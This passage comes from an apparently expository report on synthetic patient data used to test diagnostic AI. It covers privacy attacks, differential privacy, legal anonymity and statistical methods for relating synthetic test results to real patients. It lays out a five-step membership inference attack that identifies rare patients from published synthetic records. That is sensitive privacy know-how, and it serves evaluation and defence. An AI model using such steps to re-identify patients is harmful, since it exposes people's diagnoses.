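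Synthetic records contain no names, so the usual attack is membership inference, in which an attacker who already knows something about a person tries to find out whether that person is in the source data. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point out that this may be harmless if the data cover a general population, but it reveals a diagnosis if they come only from patients with one disease. Developers who want rare cases often need data from patients with one disease, such as a disease registry.

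### How a membership inference attack works

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, showed that an attacker needs only the published synthetic records, not the generator itself. Their attack has five steps:

1. The attacker obtains the target's record and a reference set of records from similar people (10,000 in the experiment).
2. The attacker draws several samples of 1,000 from the reference set, trains a generator on each, and labels the synthetic data it produces "out", because the target was not in the sample.
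3. The attacker adds the target to each sample, trains the generators again, and labels their output "in".
4. The attacker reduces each synthetic dataset to a few features, such as averages or the frequency of each value, and trains a classifier to tell "in" from "out".
5. The attacker runs the classifier on the published synthetic data.

The attacker's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

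advantage = P(guess "in" | target in) − P(guess "in" | target out)

The attacker's advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for always being right. Stadler and colleagues ran the attack on Texas hospital records with three types of generator, targeting five randomly chosen patients and five outliers, such as patients with very high hospital charges or an unusually high risk of death. The advantage was close to 0 for the randomly chosen patients. An attacker using simple summary statistics had an average advantage above 0.2 for four of the five outliers, and above 0.995 for one of them when the generator was an adversarial network called CTGAN.

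The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. One patient among 1,000 has far more influence on a generator than one among a million, and the attacker already had the target's full record. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) concludes that such models preserve privacy. But newer attacks need less preparation. The one in *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) trains no generators and uses only the synthetic data and a separate sample of real records. It looks for rare features, such as an email address, that appear in both a person's record and the synthetic data. An unusual set of diagnoses could be used the same way. The attacker can also skip most people and name only those with a clear match.

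### Why average attack scores mislead

Privacy attacks on recent generators of health records sometimes do little better than chance overall. *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports attack AUCs between 0.49 and 0.54 for its own generator and several others. Its generator fills in a patient's record from a part that the user supplies. Supplying more of a real record makes the synthetic case more realistic but also easier to trace to the patient. The attack's AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.60 when the average share supplied rose from 20% to 50%.

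Such averages can hide a few very exposed patients. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on different halves of each of seven medical datasets and measured how well an attacker could identify each patient. The attack relied on models being slightly more confident about patients they had trained on. Its accuracy was near chance overall, but it was almost always right about a small number of patients. In a mammography dataset, images with findings suspicious for cancer were about 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset.

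Knolle and colleagues tested the attack on diagnostic models, but they expect it to work on generators with little change. They found that larger models exposed more patients. For one set of skin images, the share of patients whom the attacker could identify almost perfectly rose from zero with the smallest model to 1 in 10 with a much larger one. They cite theoretical work suggesting that a model has to fit unusual training records closely to do well on unusual new patients. If that is right, some of this exposure is unavoidable when a model learns rare cases.

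*Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (2026) summarises two studies of privacy checks for synthetic data. In one, researchers attacked the similarity tests that commercial vendors use and reconstructed 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data. In the other, an average-case evaluation missed up to 94% of high-risk records.

Developers' own tests are also hard to compare. Stibbe and colleagues looked at four generators of health records and found that each had been tested with a different procedure called "membership inference". The developers of one generator trained a classifier to recognise patients from the training data, while those of another ignored the order of events in each record and used a fixed distance as the cut-off. Stibbe and colleagues propose giving a generator the first part of a real patient's record and checking whether it reproduces the rest.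 Their deliberately overtrained model did this almost perfectly for its training patients when given enough of the record. This test would be most informative if developers ran it separately on patients with rare presentations.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change what a generator produces. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure A satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and every set of possible outputs S:

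P(A(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D₂) ∈ S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values make it stronger. Adding a patient can make any output at most 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1, and at most 148 times as likely at ε = 5. Some methods also allow a very small probability of exceeding the limit.

The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε. The table shows this standard deviation and the highest probability that an attacker, starting from even odds, could assign to a person being in the data.

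| ε | Attacker's greatest possible certainty | Standard deviation of the noise in one count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 14.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.1, noise of about 14 changes a count of 3,000 patients by about 0.5%. For a diagnosis with three patients, the same noise is nearly five times the true count, and the noisy count is below zero more than a third of the time.

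A generator can't produce a negative number of patients, so some methods replace negative counts with zero. This raises the average count because it limits the low errors but not the high ones. A diagnosis with three real patients then has an average count of 6.7, and one with none has an average of 5. If 100 diagnoses on the list never occurred in the hospital, the generator would start with about 500 patients with them. A developer who checked only coverage might think that privacy protection had improved the representation of rare diagnoses.

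These figures are for a single count. If a generator uses 100 counts and one patient could appear in all of them, the simplest method divides ε by 100, which raises the noise in each count to about 1,400. More efficient methods add less noise, but reproducing unusual combinations of conditions still requires many counts, each with few patients.

The definition also limits what any protected generator can learn from one person. Suppose one patient in the source data has a blood cancer masked by a vitamin deficiency, and that without this patient the generator would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such a case in a synthetic set. With the patient, the chance can't exceed 1.1 in 1,000 at ε = 0.1, or 2.7 in 1,000 at ε = 1. If k patients share the presentation, together they can raise the chance by a factor of at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, that factor is 1.35 for three patients and 365 for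 59. Strong protection therefore lets a generator learn a presentation that dozens of patients share, but not one seen in a single patient.

### What protection does to small groups

In experiments, privacy protection has made small groups larger in some cases and smaller in others. Ganev and colleagues tested three privacy-protected generators on 49,983 Texas hospital records, dividing patients by whether they had stayed at least a week. The smaller group made up 19.5% of the total. PrivBayes, which adds noise to counts and replaces negative results with zero, made the two groups more equal in size as protection grew stronger.

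PATE-GAN, an adversarial network, generally made the smaller group even smaller. It splits the real records among several discriminators and adds noise to their votes on which records look real. If only one discriminator was trained on records of a rare kind of patient, the others can outvote it. In a test with images of handwritten digits, Ganev and colleagues cut the number of eights to a tenth of the largest class, and PATE-GAN produced no eights. It also produced none with the privacy noise switched off, so the noise was not the only cause.

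The third generator, DP-WGAN, limits how much each record can adjust the model during training and then adds noise. It kept the two groups of hospital patients at about their real sizes except under the strongest protection. But it is likely to handle rare diagnoses poorly, because a model learns a rare diagnosis from a few large adjustments, and the limit reduces those most.

A group of 19.5% is not rare, and getting its size right would not ensure that its patients were realistic. Stadler and colleagues ran a test more relevant to rare cases, adding one outlier to the source data and measuring how much this helped a model predict the risk of death for a similar patient. In one pair of patients, the outlier raised the chance of a correct prediction by 19 percentage points when the model was trained on real records with only basic anonymisation. With synthetic records from PrivBayes at ε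 = 1, the gain was 2 points. The team tested only five outliers and five similar patients, but the result is what we would expect from the definition.

More source data can reduce the damage that privacy protection does to common patterns. In the same study, models trained on 1,000 real records predicted the risk of death correctly 72.2% of the time. The figure was 68.0% for synthetic records from an unprotected version of PrivBayes and 62.0% for the protected version at ε = 10. With 5,000 source records, the two versions were almost equal, at 68.9% and 68.4%. Knolle and colleagues also cite research in which strongly protected models lost little predictive performance. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare patients, and they expect an unavoidable trade-off between privacy and performance, particularly for rare diseases.

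Privacy protection can hurt performance even on fairly common diagnoses. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) tested a model trained on protected synthetic clinical notes with ε = 6. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.59 for high blood pressure and 0.23 for acid reflux, although both were among the ten most frequent diagnosis codes. A model trained without protection also scored very differently on different codes, so frequency was not the only cause.

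A weaker guarantee also doesn't fully protect people with rare conditions. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) ran membership inference attacks on patients with rare labels in a set of clinical notes at ε = 4. The strongest attack scored 0.57 against one generator and 0.66 against another, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) proposes giving the most exposed records less influence on the generator. This is sensible for privacy, but the most exposed records are often the ones that a test of rare cases needs most.

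Faulty software can also break the guarantee. Stadler and colleagues found that the available versions of PrivBayes and PATE-GAN read the list of possible values directly from the source data. If only one patient had a certain value, its appearance in the synthetic data revealed that the patient was in the source data. At ε = 0.1, the attacker's advantage should have stayed below about 0.11, but it exceeded 0.9 for two of the five Texas outliers. The team largely fixed this by taking the lists and ranges of values from public documents and another year's records. For diagnoses, a developer can use the published list of codes, but the synthetic data may then include patients with diagnoses that nobody in the hospital had.

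### When synthetic data can replace real data

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines when synthetic data can substitute for real data. It leaves out simulations designed to evaluate models, but its argument applies if a hospital gives a developer a synthetic copy of its records and the developer treats the test score as if it came from the hospital's real patients.

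For the copy to be a valid substitute, every analysis f that the developer wants to run should give nearly the same result on the real data S and the synthetic data S̃:

f(S) ≈ f(S̃)

The analysis could be a miss rate. The copy must also protect privacy, so an attacker should not be able to tell whether any one person was in S. Kulynych and colleagues argue that no method can guarantee both accuracy and privacy for an unlimited range of analyses. Suppose a dataset gives the exact number of patients with HIV, and the exact number excluding women born in a certain week. If the hospital has only one female patient born that week, subtracting one count from the other reveals whether she has HIV. An attacker can reconstruct private details for most patients from accurate enough answers to about as many simple questions as there are patients.

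A hospital could check whether a particular analysis gives similar results on real and synthetic data by running it on both. But a hospital that knows which analysis the developer wants can run it on the real data and share only the result. This is a strong objection to making synthetic copies for AI testing, since the hospital could run the AI on its own patients and report the miss rate.

Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend synthetic copies only for narrow purposes chosen in advance. They give the 2020 US census as an example of a suitable use. After researchers showed that they could reconstruct people's answers from the 2010 results, the Census Bureau added noise in a way that preserved chosen statistics, such as the population counts used to draw electoral districts. Critics still object that the noise affects some groups more than others. Kulynych and colleagues consider synthetic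 copies unsuitable for the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for reusing health records in research, public health and drug development. Because nobody can list all of its future analyses in advance, they recommend secure computing environments or controlled access instead.

A test of rare cases falls between the two. The developer can state a narrow purpose, such as measuring how often the AI misses heart attacks without chest discomfort. But a diagnostic AI may use dozens of features together, while the methods with guarantees mostly preserve simple statistics, such as how often two or three features occur together.

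Kulynych and colleagues also consider adding synthetic data to real data, which can improve a trained model only if the synthetic data bring in information that the developer's own data lack. In a study they describe, Ktena and colleagues trained an image generator partly on outside collections, including unlabelled images from the hospitals where the model would be used. Adding the generated images made diagnosis more consistent across groups of patients. But confirming such an improvement requires labelled data from real patients in the target population, and developers often turn to synthetic data because they have too little of that data.

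Their last case is a clinical trial that recruits too few patients and fills the gap with synthetic ones. Ordinary statistical methods treat the added patients as real observations, so the confidence intervals can be wrong. Counting 59 cases generated from three real patients as 59 patients would be the same mistake. Prediction-powered inference can avoid this error for some estimates by using a small set of real outcomes to correct a larger set of predicted ones, but it works mainly when the patients are real and only some of their outcomes are missing.

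### Are synthetic health data personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, and it is unsettled whether synthetic patient data count as anonymous. *Navigating the Grey Zone*, published in April 2026 by SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data, presents the views of Vibeke Binz Vallevik and Serena Elizabeth Marshall, two researchers at the risk-management company DNV. They say that synthetic data made from real patients' data can very often count as anonymous, depending on how the synthetic data were made and who holds them.

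The legal test is whether re-identification is "reasonably likely". Vallevik and Marshall say a recent European court ruling moved attention from theoretical to practical risk. They suggest judging the risk by opportunity (what other information an attacker could get), motivation (what the data are worth) and effort (the time, cost and skill an attack takes). The same synthetic records could therefore be personal data for a hospital that holds the original records and anonymous for a developer who does not.

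It is harder to argue that data are anonymous when they describe rare cases, because relatives, patient groups and published case reports can all provide extra information. The Swiss woman's case report gives her age, diagnoses and blood counts, though not her name. Some attacks also take little effort. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models without training any model of their own, on a computer without a graphics processor, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Part of that success may reflect differences between the two hospitals' images, because the patients in each model's training data came from a different hospital than the patients outside it.

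*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) suggests that privacy risk also depends on how synthetic data are generated. Data derived from real records can reveal people with rare combinations of traits, while simulated data mostly avoid this problem because they describe hypothetical people. The paper also warns that many new profiles generated from a small minority group may closely resemble the few real people behind them. Generating dozens of cases from a handful of patients with a rare disease would carry that risk.

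Vallevik and Marshall want regulators to define "anonymous enough" because, they say, institutions hesitate to share synthetic data without a clear threshold. A single threshold based on average risk would not be enough for a test of rare cases, because the few patients who could still be identified might be the ones the test was built around.

### Ways to keep the rare cases

A hospital can add less noise by using a larger ε, or add none, and share the synthetic data only with approved users under contract. A UK working group likewise puts fidelity ahead of privacy measures built into the generator. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) tested ε values from 1 to 100 on data from a behavioural health study and concluded that ε = 5 kept adequate predictive value while substantially reducing privacy risk. At that setting, the noise added to a single count is small even when the count is only three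 patients. But the formal limit would allow an attacker to become 99.3% certain that a patient's record was in the data, so protection depends largely on real attacks being weaker than the worst case and on users keeping to the contract. Restricted access also prevents outside researchers from freely checking the test.

To test inside a secure environment, the developer sends the AI to the hospital, which runs it on real patient records and returns only the results. This keeps every detail of a rare case and makes a generator unnecessary. The developer has to trust the hospital with the software or connect securely to the hospital's system, and may not be able to examine individual errors. The hospital also needs to withhold or blur results for very small groups, because a miss rate based on one patient reveals whether the AI missed that patient's diagnosis.

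SYNTHIA's *Testing Synthetic Data Where It Matters Most* says that a single centre often treats only 50 to 100 patients with a rare disease. That could be just enough for 59 cases without a miss, and several centres could pool their results. The project also describes a different use of a secure environment. A company called TRAIN trained a generator on a registry of patients with β-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, without the records ever leaving the hospital's systems. The synthetic patients reproduced the real survival curves.

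SYNTHIA also reports that no synthetic record was identical to a real one and that adding synthetic patients could substantially increase statistical power. Neither point is very convincing, because Stadler and colleagues' attack works without identical records, and Kulynych and colleagues' objection to synthetic trial patients applies to the claim about power.

A simulator whose rules are written from published knowledge, such as Synthea or Truong and Röttger's SYNRARE, uses no private patient records, so there are no patients for membership inference to identify. The developer can therefore publish the whole test set and let others repeat the test. However, the simulator cannot reproduce presentations that nobody has described, and it often lacks the real frequencies and the links between features.

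A generator can learn common patterns from hospital records under strong privacy protection and take the rare disease from case reports and public databases. The noise added for privacy does little harm to patterns that thousands of patients share, and the rare cases use none of the hospital's privacy budget. But whoever combines the two sources may assign the disease to patients of the wrong age or with the wrong other conditions. The public cases may also have been in the tested AI's training data.

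Uppalapati and colleagues tried a partial version of this by guiding a generator with public medical databases. In their small test on ALS, membership inference had an AUC of 0.53 with the public links and 0.61 without them. This is only weak evidence that public knowledge reduces copying, because the test had so few patients and the method has no formal privacy guarantee.

The best choice depends on how many patients share the presentation. The German hospital had about 170 heart attack patients without chest discomfort. Noise at ε = 1 would change that count by less than 1%, so a protected generator could reproduce the count, though finer details such as the link with diabetes would be less accurate. For hereditary angioedema, specialist centres could test the AI on their own patients. For a blood cancer hidden by a vitamin deficiency, no hospital is likely to have enough patients for either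 approach, which leaves written rules and published cases.

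## What a synthetic test result says about real patients

Suppose a developer tests a diagnostic AI on 10,000 synthetic patients with a rare presentation, and it misses 400 of them. The miss rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 4.4%. A specialist clinic then runs the same AI on 30 real patients with that presentation, and it misses six, or 20%, with an interval of about 8% to 39%. The synthetic interval is much narrower, but the two intervals don't overlap. Unless the clinic's patients are unusually hard to diagnose, the synthetic test underestimates how often the AI misses this presentation in real patients.

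### Chance and the gap

The error in a synthetic estimate has two parts:

synthetic estimate − real miss rate = (synthetic estimate − synthetic miss rate) + (synthetic miss rate − real miss rate)

Here the synthetic miss rate means the AI's miss rate over an unlimited number of cases from the same generator. The first part of the error comes from chance and shrinks as the number of cases grows. With a million cases and the same 4% miss rate, the interval would be 3.96% to 4.04%. The second part is the gap between synthetic and real patients, which more cases from the same generator don't reduce. In the example, this gap is about 16 percentage points.

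Pooling the two sets of patients hides the gap. The AI missed 406 of 10,030 patients, or 4.05%, and the real patients barely change the result. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* that this kind of pooling often produces badly biased estimates.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) points out that synthetic data support no conclusion about real data unless we know or assume something about how the two are related. If the developer knew that the gap was at most 2 points, they could widen the interval by 2 points at each end, making it 1.6% to 6.4%, but the size of the gap is hard to find out.

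Synthetic sets can agree with one another and still differ from the real records, so comparing them does not measure their error. Reiner Benaim, Almog and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data*, repeated five studies from an Israeli hospital on synthetic copies of its records. Results for large groups of patients were close to the real ones. For two small groups of surgical patients, the share receiving a stomach-protecting drug varied widely over 1,000 synthetic sets, from 10.5 percentage points too low to 8.5 too high. A developer comparing those sets could at least see that the result was unreliable. In another of the studies, however, the rate of kidney injury among diabetic patients after an MRI scan was too low in all five synthetic sets shown, and a developer who saw only those sets might have mistaken their agreement for accuracy.

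### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Synthetic cases are much better for finding faults than for ruling them out. Suppose an AI tells a synthetic patient with hereditary angioedema and a swelling throat to wait until morning. If a specialist agrees that such a patient could exist, that one case is enough to give the developer a fault to investigate, but it doesn't show how many real patients the AI would fail.

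A passed test supports a much narrower conclusion. Let u be the share of real patients whose presentation is missing from the test set. Then:

real miss rate = (1 − u) × m₁ + u × m₂

where m₁ is the miss rate for presentations in the test set and m₂ is the rate for those left out. The test provides evidence only about m₁. Even if m₁ is zero, the real miss rate could be anything from zero to u. At the German hospital's rate, a test set of heart attacks that all involve chest discomfort leaves out 19% of patients, so a perfect score is compatible with a real miss rate of 19%. Ten million more cases with chest discomfort would not change that. For presentations that doctors have not yet recognised, nobody knows u either.

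### Using synthetic cases to rank systems

A hospital choosing between several AI systems may only need to know which is best. Synthetic cases could rank the systems correctly even if every score is too high.

*Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (Tushar and Rubin, 2026) tested this with five public models that answer questions about images, using 85,021 synthetic and 26,085 real slices from lung scans. For detecting a nodule (a small lump) and estimating its size, the rank correlation between synthetic and real results was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. For naming the lobe of the lung containing the nodule, the correlation was 0.80, and the best model on synthetic scans was never the best on real ones.

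The detection result is less impressive than it looks. In three of the four versions of the test, a box or outline marked any nodule, so a model could do well by detecting the mark. The hospital would have picked the best of the five models, but even that one scored only 0.653 on unmarked real scans, where guessing would score 0.5.

To find out why the lobe ranking failed, Tushar and Rubin used pairs of synthetic images with the same nodule in two different patients' scans. Accuracy on lobes depended more on the surrounding scan than on the nodule, while accuracy on detection and size depended more on the nodule. This check needs no labelled real scans, so a developer could use it as an early warning, but three tasks are too few to show how reliable it is.

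### Synthetic test sets for small groups

A developer who has some real patients from a small group, but too few for a precise estimate, could use them to generate more. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, proposed the following method:

1. Train a generator on the whole real test set, including the small group.
2. Generate many synthetic patients who belong to the group.
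3. Run the AI on them and calculate its average score.
4. Repeat with several separately trained generators. The mean of their scores is the estimate, and two standard deviations either side give an interval.

Adding synthetic cases for a small patient group provides no new information about that group. It reduces chance error by using patterns from the other patients in the test set, but it may create a gap between the test result and the AI's performance on real patients in the group. The tradeoff is worthwhile if the group resembles the other patients in most respects.

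In tests on five medical and financial datasets, synthetic data usually gave better estimates of a model's accuracy than real test data alone. For groups defined by two features, such as race and sex, the estimates were off by an average of about 12 points with synthetic data and 20 with real test data alone. But those averages leave out every group with fewer than 100 people, and so would exclude most rare presentations.

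The results also depended heavily on the generator. In a comparison of three generators on five racial groups, two were wrong by 16 to 38 points. The best gave errors of 3 points or less for four groups but nearly 18 points for the fifth. That fifth group made up 9% of the data, while two groups of 1% each had errors of about 1 point, so group size was a poor guide to the error.

When van Breugel and colleagues cut groups to fewer than ten real cases, the intervals became 10 to 20 points wide, and the team advises collecting more data for groups that small. Even those intervals may be too narrow, because they measure only how much the generators' results differ, and generators trained on the same few patients can all have the same error.

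Borrowing is especially risky for atypical presentations. A generator whose training data includes only three heart attack patients with breathlessness and no chest pain will take most of the details for such cases from patients with chest pain. It may then give the patients without chest pain unrealistically prompt treatment, as the simple heart attack module does.

### Correcting a synthetic estimate with real cases

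Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of real cases to measure the gap and remove it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for researchers who have a few verified outcomes and many cheap predictions. For a miss rate, let Yᵢ be 1 if the AI misses real patient i and 0 if it doesn't, and let fᵢ be a prediction of Yᵢ. If n patients have both values and N others have only a prediction, the estimate is:

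θ̂ = (average of f over the N patients) − (average of f − Y over the n patients)

The 95% confidence interval is:

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(σ²₁ ÷ n + σ²₂ ÷ N)

where σ²₁ is the variance of f − Y and σ²₂ is the variance of f. The predictions can be poor without biasing the estimate. However, both groups of patients must come from the same population, and the n outcomes must play no part in making the predictions.

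To apply this to synthetic cases, a developer has to pair some of them with real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) did this with robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They recreated real test set-ups in a simulator, ran the robot in both, and used the differences to correct the results of a larger number of simulated runs. This reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%, but it did not help when the simulator was too unrealistic. The medical equivalent would be to create a matching synthetic case for each real patient.

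Suppose each of the 30 real patients in the opening example has a synthetic twin. The AI misses six of the patients but only one of the twins, whose original is among the six. The average of f − Y is −5/30, so the corrected miss rate is 4% + 16.7% = 20.7%. The correction removes the bias, but the 10,000 synthetic cases add almost no precision. The interval is 7% to 34%, and the same approximation gives 6% to 34% for the real patients alone.

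The synthetic cases would add much more if the AI's results on the twins closely matched its results on the original patients. Suppose the AI misses 20% of the synthetic cases and seven of the twins, including the twins of all six missed patients. The corrected estimate is then 16.7%, with an interval of 10% to 23%. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of real cases needed falls by roughly R², the square of the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is about 14% in the first example and 82% in the second.

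A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) reduces the influence of poor predictions with a weight λ:

θ̂ = (average of Y over the n patients) + λ × (average of f over the N patients − average of f over the n patients)

If λ is 0, only the real outcomes count, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The software estimates the best λ from the data, but the estimate can be poor when there are few real cases. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for normally distributed data, the method beats real cases alone only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2). The threshold is 0.19 for 30 real cases, 0.35 for ten and 1 for three, so with three cases no prediction could help. The exact thresholds differ for misses, which are yes-or-no data.

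A developer who builds a generator from 30 patients and then corrects its results with the same 30 also risks reporting confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated a similar problem by fitting predictions to the same labelled cases it used for the correction. When a tenth of the cases had labels, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time.

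*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a more cautious method that falls back on real data when the synthetic data are poor. The method limits the error rate whatever the quality of the synthetic data. The drawback, as Tan and Zrnic explain, is that it never relies on synthetic data much more than the real data would justify.

### Restoring the true frequencies

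Test sets usually contain far more rare cases than real life does, so the overall score needs reweighting:

overall miss rate = Σ (real share of group g) × (miss rate in group g)

In the earlier example of heart attacks with and without chest discomfort, weighting the two kinds by their real shares gave an overall miss rate of 13.6%. If each kind makes up half of the test set, the raw miss rate is 27.5%. If the developer knows only that between 10% and 30% of real heart attacks occur without chest discomfort, the reweighted rate is between 9.5% and 18.5%.

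Oversampling atypical cases barely reduces the precision of the overall average. With 500 typical and 500 atypical cases, the reweighted average has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, the same as with 1,000 cases in the natural mix. The margin for the atypical group alone falls from 7.1 points to 4.4.

False alarms also need to be reweighted to match how common the disease is among real patients. Suppose an AI detects 95% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 95% of those without it. In a test set where half the patients have the disease, 95% of its alarms are correct. In a population where 1 person in 50,000 has the disease, only about 1 alarm in 2,600 would be correct.

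Reweighting assumes that the synthetic cases in each group resemble the real patients in it. It can't repair unrealistic cases or supply a missing group. Van Breugel and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they used US records to predict how accurate several models would be for British patients with prostate cancer. They took the distribution of a few features from the British data and generated the other features from US patterns. Their predictions were off by about 2 points on average, compared with roughly 25 when they used the US test set unchanged. When they matched only one feature, the assumption failed.

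### When there are almost no real cases

If a model correctly diagnoses all three real patients it is tested on, the result is still compatible with a true miss rate as high as 63%. A developer with so few real cases has to get information about the gap between synthetic and real performance from somewhere else.

Tan and Zrnic suggest using earlier tests, which in medicine could be tests on other diseases for which the developer has both real and synthetic patients. The developer subtracts the synthetic miss rate from the real one for each of these diseases, then adds the range of these gaps to the synthetic miss rate for the new disease. By their formula, a 95% interval requires at least 39 earlier diseases, and with exactly 39 the range runs from the smallest gap to the largest. If those gaps ranged from −2 to +25 percentage points, a synthetic miss rate of 4% would give an interval of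 2% to 29% for the real miss rate.

The method assumes that the new disease could just as well have been any of the earlier ones, which Tan and Zrnic call task exchangeability. In their test on US opinion surveys, with 33 earlier questions, the widened intervals contained the true averages about as often as intended, while intervals that treated synthetic answers as real were far too narrow. But the assumption is doubtful for rare diseases, because the diseases with enough real patients for a comparison are the better-known ones, and generators probably do worse on diseases that doctors have described less fully. The developer can give more weight to similar diseases, and Tan and Zrnic show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the assumption fails. However, nobody can measure the size of that failure without real patients.

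If the developer has a few real cases, they can calculate one 97.5% interval from those cases and another from the earlier diseases, then keep only the overlap. The overlap still has at least 95% coverage if the assumption holds.

### Circular tests

A high score means little if the synthetic cases come from the same rules or model as the system under test. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a test with both problems and acknowledges its limits.

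TrialTriage screens patients with pancreatic cancer for early drug trials. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, extracts seven facts, such as age and liver test results, from a short description of the patient. A fixed set of rules then classifies the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous, and the system emails the trial's investigator about ambiguous cases. To test it, Kern had Claude, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4 write 30 cases each, using the same seven criteria that the rules apply. TrialTriage classified all 90 correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 100% for its accuracy.

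That interval accounts only for chance. The seven criteria defined both the cases and the correct answers, so the test could not include a patient whose eligibility depended on anything else. Real trials of this kind often have more than 60 criteria. Kern therefore presents the result as evidence that the software follows its rules, not that it would work in a clinic. The cases were also easy, since five human reviewers averaged 96.7% on the set Claude wrote.

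The test did find one fault in TrialTriage's rules. They recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", the term used in some of Grok's cases, and TrialTriage disagreed with the answer key on more than half of the cases in that evaluation. Eighty earlier cases, 50 written by ChatGPT for a first version and 30 by Claude, had not revealed the fault. Kern corrected the rules and reran the same cases, so the perfect score came from a system adjusted to fit them. An independent check would need new cases.

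Claude both wrote cases and read them, so it might have found its own wording easier to interpret. Kern looked for such an advantage and found none, but when every score is 100%, no difference can show. A better check would use harder cases and have at least two models answer both their own and each other's:

own-case advantage = (A's score − B's score on A's cases) − (A's score − B's score on B's cases)

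If model A is simply better, it leads by the same amount on both sets and the result is zero. A positive result suggests at least one of the models benefits from answering its own cases. The same check would help explain why Kimi 2.5 came first on the Synthetic Hospital records it helped write.

A test can also be circular, less obviously, when its synthetic and real cases share source data. Tushar and Rubin drew their synthetic nodules from the same public collections as their real test scans, so they removed the nodules from one collection at a time and checked whether the best model on the remaining synthetic scans was also the best on that collection's real scans. The same model was best on both in 26 of 28 comparisons for detection, 19 for size and none for lobes, so overlap doesn't fully explain the good results for detection and size.

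### A more defensible design

Before building a generator, the developer should set aside real cases of the presentation for the final check. For hereditary angioedema, these could come from specialist clinics and published case reports. Nobody should use them to write rules, train the generator, choose prompts or adjust the AI. Reports published after its training ended are best, because the AI can't have memorised them. If the developer changes the AI after seeing the results, the next check needs new cases.

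The developer can use the synthetic cases for paired tests that change one feature at a time. Suppose 100 synthetic heart attack patients each appear twice, once with chest pain and once with breathlessness instead. If b is the number diagnosed only with chest pain and c the number diagnosed only with breathlessness, then:

difference in miss rate = (b − c) ÷ 100

With b = 30 and c = 2, the AI's miss rate is 28 percentage points higher when patients are breathless, with an interval of about 18 to 38 points. Some flaws in the synthetic patients affect both versions equally and cancel out, so the direction of the difference is more likely to hold for real patients than its exact size. The developer can use the reserved cases to check whether the direction holds. The developer should report synthetic and real miss rates separately for each presentation, with the number of cases used to calculate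 each rate.

Testing should continue after release, whether or not a regulator requires it. Checking only the patients the AI flags will never reveal a miss, so doctors also need to check some of those it clears. They can check suspicious cases more often if the calculation allows for it. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use an estimate that, with a single predictor, takes this form:

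θ̂ = (1 ÷ n) × Σ [fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ ÷ πᵢ]

Here n is now the total number of patients, πᵢ is the chance that an expert checks patient i, and ξᵢ is 1 if the expert does and 0 if not. A patient with a 1-in-10 chance of being checked counts ten times if checked. Every patient needs some chance of being checked, or errors on a whole group of patients could go uncorrected.

Brawand and colleagues tested the method on AI-written summaries of hospital laboratory results, with two language models predicting whether each summary matched the patient's record. Across all their experiments, the method could give narrower intervals than methods with one predictor, though the gain varied. The team created the mismatches by altering the records, so the summary experiment does not show how well the method would measure an AI's own mistakes.

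For very rare diseases, it would be more efficient to start with patients whom specialists have just diagnosed and check the AI's earlier output for them. With a disease as slow to diagnose as hereditary angioedema, some misses would take many years to find, and others would never be found. But each miss found this way gives the developer a real presentation to add to the next synthetic test set.

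## What regulators accept as evidence

A manufacturer has to show that a diagnostic AI is safe and works as intended before selling it. Device laws in the UK, the US and the EU do not settle how much a test on synthetic cases can contribute to that evidence. Regulators and their advisers have mostly discussed the question in drafts, reports and discussion papers, which manufacturers do not have to follow.

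### Binding law and everything else

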